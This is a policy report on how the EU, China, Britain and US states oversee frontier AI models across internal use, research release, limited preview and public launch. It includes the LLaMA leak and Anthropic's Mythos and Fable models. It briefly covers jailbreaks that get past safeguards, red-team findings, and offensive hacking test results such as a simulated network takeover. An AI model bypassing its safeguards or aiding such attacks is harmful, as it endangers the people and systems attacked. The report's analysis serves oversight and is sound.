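# Government Oversight of Large AI Models Between Research Use and Public Release

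## The stages between laboratory and public, and the forms oversight can take

When a company trains a large AI model, the kind of system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, its staff usually work with the model first. Outside researchers or chosen customers may get access next, and only later can anyone sign up. For years the companies alone decided when a model moved to a wider audience. In 2026 the United States government began reviewing some of the most capable models before launch. This gave practical importance to an older policy question about whether a government should examine a powerful model before the public gets it and, if so, with what powers.

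The debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that roughly match or exceed the most capable in existence. Laws often define them by the amount of computing used in training. Governments care about these models because the same skills can be used to help or to harm. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and much the same is true of skill in advanced biology.

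A model's weights are the numbers that make it work. Training adjusts them repeatedly (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026, glossary), and anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most users never handle the weights and instead reach the model through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets another program send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. Safeguards are measures to keep a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse them or screening its inputs and outputs with separate software. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find such weaknesses before an enemy does.

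An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past models' safeguards about half the time. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testing organisation FAR.AI defined a deliberately low standard of reasonable protection against a set of jailbreaks that anyone can readily find, and several frontier models failed to meet it. Because safeguards are this unreliable, it matters a good deal who can access a model and whether the developer can see what they do with it.

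### From internal use to open weights

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, placed systems from 2018 to 2022 on six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included. More open release makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for the developer to control what happens to it.

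Solaiman's levels are mostly based on the technical means of access to a model. Who has access matters at least as much to a government deciding when to step in, and sorting by audience gives five stages.

| Stage | Who has access | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Only the company that built the model | All use, if it keeps logs | Yes, at once |
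| Research release | Outside researchers, under conditions, for study | Use on its own servers; very little once it hands over the weights | Yes on its own servers; not reliably for copies |
| Limited preview | A chosen group of customers or partners | Requests and answers, and who sent them | Yes, customer by customer |
| General availability | Anyone who accepts the terms, paid or free | The same, but at a scale that calls for automated screening | Yes, for one user or for everyone |
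| Open-weight release | Anyone with enough hardware | Nothing on other people's machines | No |

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, found mounting evidence that companies sometimes run models internally for a long time before release. It argued that they may have reasons to keep their best future models in-house altogether. The obvious reason is to automate research on the next model. It is also hard to say where research ends. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model in daily operational use inside a company may still pass as "research" and so escape rules that cover deployment but exempt research.

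The most important choice in a research release is how researchers access the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read answers, with minimal background information. White-box access lets them examine the model's internals and comes with comprehensive documentation, and grey-box access lies between the two. A developer can in principle provide even deep access on its own machines, without giving out the weights. Once it sends out copies, it has to trust the recipients not to share them. Solaiman called gating an unreliable technical control for downloadable systems, because researchers share things within their own circles. In 2022, Stability AI tried to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but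 they leaked after 12 days.

Limited preview and general availability usually run on the same infrastructure and differ in who may log in. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes how this infrastructure lets the provider identify users, cap how much they use, and block them at any time. But monitoring raises privacy worries, particularly where customers send confidential material, and filters that wrongly block requests drive legitimate users away.

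An open-weight release gives all of this up. Users can run the model unobserved and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Taking the files down from a hosting site makes them harder to get but does not affect the copies people already have. *Beyond Release* points out that open models are not available to everyone in practice. Running the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 locally took at least $200,000 worth of processors in early 2025, although small models derived from a leading Chinese system, DeepSeek-R1, ran on a personal computer. In November 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. If the gap stays that small, holding back a frontier model will delay open access to similar capabilities only by months.

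### GPT-2, ChatGPT and LLaMA

OpenAI ran the first well-known staged release with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and MIT Technology Review put the version released that day at 8% of that size. OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August.

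Meanwhile, OpenAI chose four research organisations to study the full model under a legal agreement that it also published for others to reuse. Cornell University tested how convincing people found the text, the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might exploit the model, and groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI considered their results when deciding whether to release the full model. Cornell's subjects gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. Nine months after the announcement, OpenAI released the full model, including its weights, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

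Many language researchers thought OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was pointless from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, recorded a largely negative academic reaction, including the charge that OpenAI was seeking media attention. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. OpenAI had expected this and said the delay was meant to give the field time for discussion, which it did. The absence of misuse is hard to interpret because it is equally consistent with a successful precaution and with a model that was never very dangerous. No government took part in the process, although OpenAI urged governments to start tracking what such systems could do.

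OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview" and invited everyone to try it free of charge (OpenAI, 2022). The company wanted feedback from real users, and it added a filter for unsafe content that it expected to miss some unsafe material and block some safe material. A million people signed up within five days, according to chief executive Sam Altman, and UBS analysts estimated that the product had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. This was general availability by any sensible definition. The case is relevant to drafting research exemptions because OpenAI used "research" to describe what it hoped to learn, not to limit who could use the product.

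Three months later Meta, Facebook's parent company, tried to limit a release to researchers. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered language models of up to 65 billion parameters under a noncommercial licence, and Meta approved applicants case by case from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Approved researchers received the weights themselves. Within days someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to switch off.

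Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its approach, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It appeared to be sending takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but these could do little about the torrents. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said the model had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

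In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) that June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley responded to the leak by asking Meta's chief executive how many researchers the company had approved, what precautions it had taken against onward sharing, and whether it had considered an API instead. At the time, Washington could do little more than ask. The senators acknowledged that handing over a full model permits research that closed systems do not, and the LLaMA misuse they could cite was modest, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. The leak is good evidence that a developer can lose control of a research release within days, but much weaker evidence that great harm follows, at least for a model of LLaMA's ability.

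### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious and previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it offered a limited preview for defensive security work, through a programme also called Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access.

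A limited preview postpones the risks of public release and lets selected organizations use the model in the meantime. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) measured the effect of this access by comparing 13 Glasswing firms with firms that Anthropic's terms exclude, chiefly Chinese technology companies. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed them no more slowly than before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. Independent researchers, who look for flaws in return for bounties, had no access. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and shifted to other companies' software.

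These figures are relative and have limitations. Anthropic picked the firms, China has its own disclosure rules, and nobody can count the flaws that remain undiscovered. Still, the effect is large, so whoever chooses the participants in a preview, in this case a private company, gives them a real advantage. Mosk compares the result to an export control because it allocates a strategic technology along geopolitical lines.

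On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". It also predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It planned a similar arrangement for selected biology researchers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

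Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests. When they detect one involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to investigate attacks spread over many requests. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with developers, made progress towards one in a brief testing period.

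The statements of 2 June and 9 June are hard to reconcile. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. The earlier post called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Anthropic conceded at launch that Fable 5's were broader than it would like and would block harmless requests. That does not fully explain how the safeguards went from "yet to develop" to "robust enough" in seven days, and outsiders had only the company's word and a few test results by which to judge the change.

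The US government forced both models off the market on 12 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back by 1 July. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the same two-track design, with Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier access programme to which security professionals could apply. The stages are therefore no longer strictly successive. One model can be in limited preview and general availability at the same time, in two versions that differ by a layer of safeguards.

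### What an authority may do

Government oversight of the stages between laboratory and public release takes five forms, which differ in what the authority may do: receive information, get notice, test, approve, or halt.

The mildest form of oversight is a disclosure duty, which requires a developer to publish or report facts about a model but gives nobody the power to stop its release. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. The usefulness of such a duty depends on what developers must report, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects that the law does not specify what information about internal use the summaries should contain.

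Under a notice requirement, a developer must tell the authority about a particular event, such as a planned launch, before or when it happens. This gives officials at least a chance to react, whereas quarterly summaries may reach them after the public already has the model. Companies sometimes give notice voluntarily. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it had already been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

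Testing lets an authority check a model's abilities for itself. UK AISI tests models, as does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, and that in 3 of 10 attempts it completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network with no active defenders. On a CAISI test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Such results can confirm or contradict a developer's own account, but on their own they don't block a release. If the law requires a test before launch but sets no deadline for finishing it, the developer has to wait, and the test works much like an approval.

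Under release approval, or licensing, a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it. Under a halting power, the developer may go ahead unless the government orders it to suspend or restrict the model, as happened to Fable 5. The two differ in who is harmed when officials are slow or undecided. Slow approval harms the developer and everyone who would have benefited from the model, while a slow halting decision leaves the model in use and harms any victims of misuse. Governments can also get a similar effect by asking. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

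"Pre-release review" covers any examination of a model by a government, or by a body it designates, before the model becomes generally available. It may involve only testing, or it may end in a decision on whether to approve the model. People who argue about pre-release review often have different versions in mind.

Each power's usefulness also depends on the stage a model has reached. Anthropic was able to cut off every user's access to Fable 5 on the day the order came because it controlled access to the servers running the model. An order to Meta in March 2023 could not have removed LLaMA from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. A government that wants to influence how an open-weight model is used has to act before publication. It can also intervene after the release of a hosted model, though users may already have done harm by then.

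## Where European, Chinese and British law separate research from public supply

Legal systems differ in when an authority can begin to use its powers over a model. In the European Union, most duties begin when a company first supplies a model commercially to anyone on the European market, though some apply during training. In China, duties begin when a company opens a service to the public. Britain has no statute that sets a starting point.

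### The European research exclusions

The EU's 2024 AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems and gave the European Commission new powers over some products. It did not change the research exclusions, the definition of market placement or the duties for powerful models.

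*Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the current wording of the two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Because of the word "sole", a university that trains a model purely to study how training works should qualify, but a company that trains one to study and then sell should not.

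Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity", whoever carries it out, until the developer places the model on the market or puts the system into service. Recital 25, an explanatory passage reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exemption to product-oriented research, so commercial laboratories benefit too. Under the recital's closing lines, other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when people use them to do research, so a chatbot sold to chemists is still covered.

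Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary trials of a system outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer can run such trials without the system counting as placed on the market only under the conditions of Article 57, on supervised "sandboxes", or Article 60, on high-risk systems. The Omnibus extended Article 60 to more kinds of high-risk product. Neither article gives companies general permission to test frontier models on the public.

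### What counts as placing a model on the market

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines "placing on the market" as the first "making available" of a system or general-purpose model in the Union. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Neither definition depends on how many people receive the model or what the company calls the release.

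The law firm Freshfields lists the examples that the European Commission's guidelines give of placing a model on the market: an API, a public download hub, a cloud service, a physical copy, a copy on a customer's own infrastructure, and a chatbot on a website. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who disagrees with them should expect to argue the point in court.

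Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it reaches the market. Read literally, the exclusion means that a frontier model still in the laboratory is not yet a general-purpose AI model, however capable it is. This fits poorly with the duties that apply during development.

A separate term, "putting into service", covers supplying a system either to a customer for first use or for the provider's "own use in the Union". The term applies only to systems, and much of the argument about internal use depends on the Act having no equivalent for models.

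### Duties that start before launch

The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That is a hundred times the 10^23 the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies budget for computing power in advance, so a developer may well know before training finishes that its model will meet the threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the notification must include the estimated compute and how it was estimated.

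A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

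The Act exempts development, yet the duty to notify can begin during training. The Commission seems to reconcile the two by applying the duty to models intended for the market. Its FAQ asks for notification of models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". A developer with no plan to sell in Europe would therefore have a reasonable argument for not notifying.

activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out what a provider of a model with systemic risk must then do. It must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate risks that arise from development, market placement or use. It must also report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Open-source developers escape some of the Act's ordinary paperwork, but not these duties. None of them involves waiting for permission.

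The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025. Most relevant providers have signed it, according to the Commission, though Meta refused. A provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it meets its obligations.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) quotes the Code's main commitment, under which signatories assess systemic risk throughout a model's life and proceed with development, release or use only if they find that risk acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk in a safety framework, due within four weeks of notifying the Commission. They must also get qualified outside evaluators to test the model before launch, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator.

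The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. As Pistillo notes, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and outline its methods for developing the model further over the next six months. The report is due by the time the model reaches the market, but a company acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim one. The AI Office could therefore receive its first full account of a model's risks on launch day or three weeks later. This makes the Code a system of notice and disclosure that gives officials very little time to object to a release.

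The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the Union by formally approving it. Its recitals also state that the codes create no presumption of conformity. Providers can still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. Companies that build on a model can also report its provider to the Commission through a channel described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026).

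The European Commission's strongest power is in *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, under which it "may request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring such a request. For a large developer, the request is therefore effectively an order. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

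The safer reading of Article 93 is that the Commission can use this power to halt a model only once the model is placed on the market, and that Europe has no general power to approve models before then. The article does not expressly limit restrictions to models already on the market. However, "withdraw" and "recall" imply that someone already has the model, and a developer could cite the exemption for pre-market work.

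The Omnibus added a second route, through products, by giving the AI Office exclusive charge of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. These should include the best-known chatbots. The Office can order access to a system, inspect company premises, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover and respond to breaches with measures up to withdrawal or recall. These powers enforce the rules for systems, such as bans on particular uses, so a concern about a model's abilities is not always grounds for removing the chatbot.

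One part of the Omnibus does amount to approval before release. The AI Office will be responsible for pre-market assessments of high-risk systems that it supervises and that need an outside check. Whether a system needs this check depends on its purpose, such as remote biometric identification, not on how powerful its model is. The high-risk rules start to apply only in December 2027.

### China: filing before a public launch

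China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. This exclusion is much wider than the European ones because it covers use as well as research. An April 2023 draft had required a security assessment before any public launch. The final version requires one only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", but regulators read that phrase broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

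The Measures are less strict on paper than in practice. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithms under 2022 rules, which allow filing up to ten working days after a service starts. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs a separate filing process for generative AI that a public chatbot must complete before it opens.

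A company applies through its provincial CAC office. It submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. Officials try out the service themselves before the file goes to the national regulator. Under technical requirements from 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions across 31 categories of risk, beginning with political content, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permissible ones, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything.

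By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, 238 of them that year. The total was 346 by the end of March 2025, and the CAC has kept adding to the list. Products that only call an already filed model go through a lighter registration with the local office. These totals count services, not frontier models, and many are narrow commercial tools.

China's "filing" procedure works as release approval, because officials test a service and the company cannot open it to the public until they accept it. Baidu, for example, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once regulators had cleared it. Of the three jurisdictions, China has the strictest control over public launch, but most of that control concerns what a chatbot may say. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a government could judge whether a model helps people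 build weapons or break into computers.

### Britain: a promise and existing law

No British statute requires a developer to notify anyone, submit to a test or obtain approval before releasing a frontier model. A 2023 white paper set out five principles, including safety and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on those who develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The promise referred to developing models, not supplying them, so a law in those terms could apply at an earlier stage of a model's life than the EU's main rules.

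In the meantime, UK AISI has no legal power to insist on testing a model. Of the general laws that still apply, data protection law comes closest to a check before launch because it requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data in advance. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, because it suspected that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot My AI before launch. Snap redid the assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without ordering Snap to take the chatbot offline. Because data protection law covers personal information, it gives the regulator no authority over a model's hacking or biological abilities.

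In November 2025, British ministers proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. Such testing could otherwise be a crime. The proposal would allow it but not require it.

### Four hard cases

In all four of the following cases, general law applies in Britain, but no duty specific to frontier models does. The European and Chinese rules are more interesting.

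If a company repeated Meta's LLaMA release today, giving the weights to approved researchers, some of them in Europe, the lack of a charge would not in itself exempt it from the EU AI Act. Its lawyers would argue that a noncommercial licence is not "commercial activity", but the Commission could reply that the phrase is interpreted broadly in EU product law, as supply in a business setting. Article 2(6) of the Act would exempt the company only if it had built the model solely for scientific research.

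The company's obligations depend on the model's size. Training the largest LLaMA took about 5 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per word fragment of training text. That is above the threshold for a general-purpose model but about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk, so the company would have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. A more open release would carry fewer obligations, because the exemption from technical documentation requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

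The leak probably does not count as the developer newly placing the model on the market, since "supply" suggests a deliberate act and an anonymous uploader does not act for the company. If another firm then built the leaked model into a product for European customers, the Commission might treat that firm as the model's provider, as it already does under its guidelines when the original developer has clearly ruled out the European market. In China, sharing weights with researchers falls outside the Measures, but anyone who ran a public chatbot on the leaked copy would have to file.

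**A free "research preview" with millions of users** is the easiest of the four cases. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a research preview. The Commission lists a web chatbot as an example of market placement, and free supply counts. The testing exemption in Article 2(8) does not apply, because it ends at market placement. China would require filing before the service opened. Lawyers could dispute little except whether a given company is acting commercially, and a company that collects feedback to improve its products would struggle to deny that it is.

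European law has no category for a limited preview, such as one for fifty firms. If even one participant in the Union receives commercial access through an API, the developer has very likely placed the model on the market. For a model with systemic risk, the Model Report would then be due at the preview rather than months later at general availability. Even if the developer called the preview a test, the firms would be using the model on their own real software, and Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. If every participant were outside the Union, the developer would have a much better case that it had not placed the model on the market.

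Chinese law probably leads to the opposite result, because fifty invited companies are not obviously "the public". The Measures do not define the term, and lawyers disagree about whether it can include business customers. A participant that built the model into a service for consumers would need to file or register that service.

Lawyers disagree most about models that never leave the company. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets the Act as regulating only models on the EU market, which would exclude a purely internal one. The European Commission's FAQ counts internal use as market placement if the model supports a process essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. Using a model to sort job applications in Paris would therefore count.

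Sources also differ on whether the exemption for internal use covers models with systemic risk. Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to serving outside customers and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also excludes these models from the exemption. The later FAQ lists only the tests about outside customers and people's rights.

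Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the fullest case that the EU AI Act covers internal use. Pistillo argues that a company that makes a system available to its own staff in Europe has put it into service for its "own use in the Union". The Act also covers organisations in the Union that use AI systems, and some outside it whose systems produce output that people use there. On this reading, the Act covers internal use unless the company developed and uses the system solely for scientific research, and work that precedes internal use stays exempt.

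That argument is strongest for systems running in European offices and weaker for a bare model on servers in California, because "putting into service" does not cover models and EU courts do not let a recital override the articles it explains. Pistillo calls the question open, and the Court of Justice has not yet settled it.

The rules are easier to apply to a model that is kept internal only temporarily. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and outside estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Under today's rules, a company that planned to sell such a model in Europe would have to notify the Commission before or during those six months and assess the model's risks throughout that period. If the company never intended to release the model, the duty to notify would also be in doubt. China's Measures don't raise this question because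 they exclude organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public.

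## What American statutes require before release, and what they leave out

Congress has passed no law on the release of frontier models, and the federal review that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 is voluntary. An American developer's statutory duties therefore come from the states, though bills before Congress could override state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at frontier models. As of early December 2026, California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

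### Launch day in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law, archived in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

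The main duty begins when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. One paying customer is enough. Access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count, so sending a model to UK AISI or a hired red team is not a deployment. A limited preview is a deployment if the participants mainly use the model for their own work, as the Project Glasswing partners did.

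A research release is harder to classify. A university group that measures a model's biases is evaluating it, but a group that uses the model to build translation software probably isn't. Illinois added the word "researching" to its version of the exception, which helps scholars who study the model itself but would not cover a chemist who uses the model to study chemistry.

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a model. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security,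 if they explain the redactions as far as they safely can.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
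- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

SB 53's wording on cyberattacks seems to exclude any attack in which a person supervises the model, however much damage it does. A criminal who closely directs a model while breaking into a bank would be supervising it. Yet help for human attackers was a large part of the reason Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. A developer could comply with SB 53 and publish very little about that danger.

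Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they set their risk thresholds, apply safeguards, protect unreleased weights and manage internal use. SB 53 does not specify the thresholds, but a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so it can't lawfully launch a model that its framework rules out as too risky. This is the closest SB 53 comes to limiting release. A company may change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with reasons. On its face, that lets a company loosen its framework, launch a model and explain the change weeks later.

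Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer also has to publish a transparency report, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. For the smallest company covered by the penalties, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, while the maximum fine for breaking the EU's rules is at least 3%.

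### New York dropped its ban, and Illinois added auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further, prohibiting a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She recorded the agreement in her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes. She signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks SB 53.

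The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original article, which contained the ban, with one that has no provision forbidding a company to deploy a model because of the risk it poses. Like California, New York now requires a framework and a transparency report, and it uses California's definition of "deploy" word for word.

Under a new clause, from January 2027 no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the bill gives the office no ground for rejecting a complete statement because a model is dangerous. A company that operates without a statement on file faces a civil penalty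 of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

The office's power to make rules may matter more. The office can consider further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. It could arguably use this power to require developers to report a planned launch in advance, but not to let officials block the launch.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It is the first to require a yearly independent audit of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires auditors to have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer. Auditors may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of their report within 30 days of receiving it.

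The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls, which is different from testing a model. A company could faithfully follow a weak framework and get a clean report. Because the audit is annual, a model may have been on sale for months before an auditor looks at how the company handled its launch.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 |
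|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Transparency report | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Access that is not deployment | To develop or evaluate the model | To develop or evaluate the model | To research, develop or evaluate the model |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
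| Company filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Official power to stop a release | None | None | None |

All three states shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Connecticut also passed an AI law in May 2026, but according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, its provisions on frontier AI protect whistleblowers and do not regulate launches.

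### SB 1047 and the Biden order

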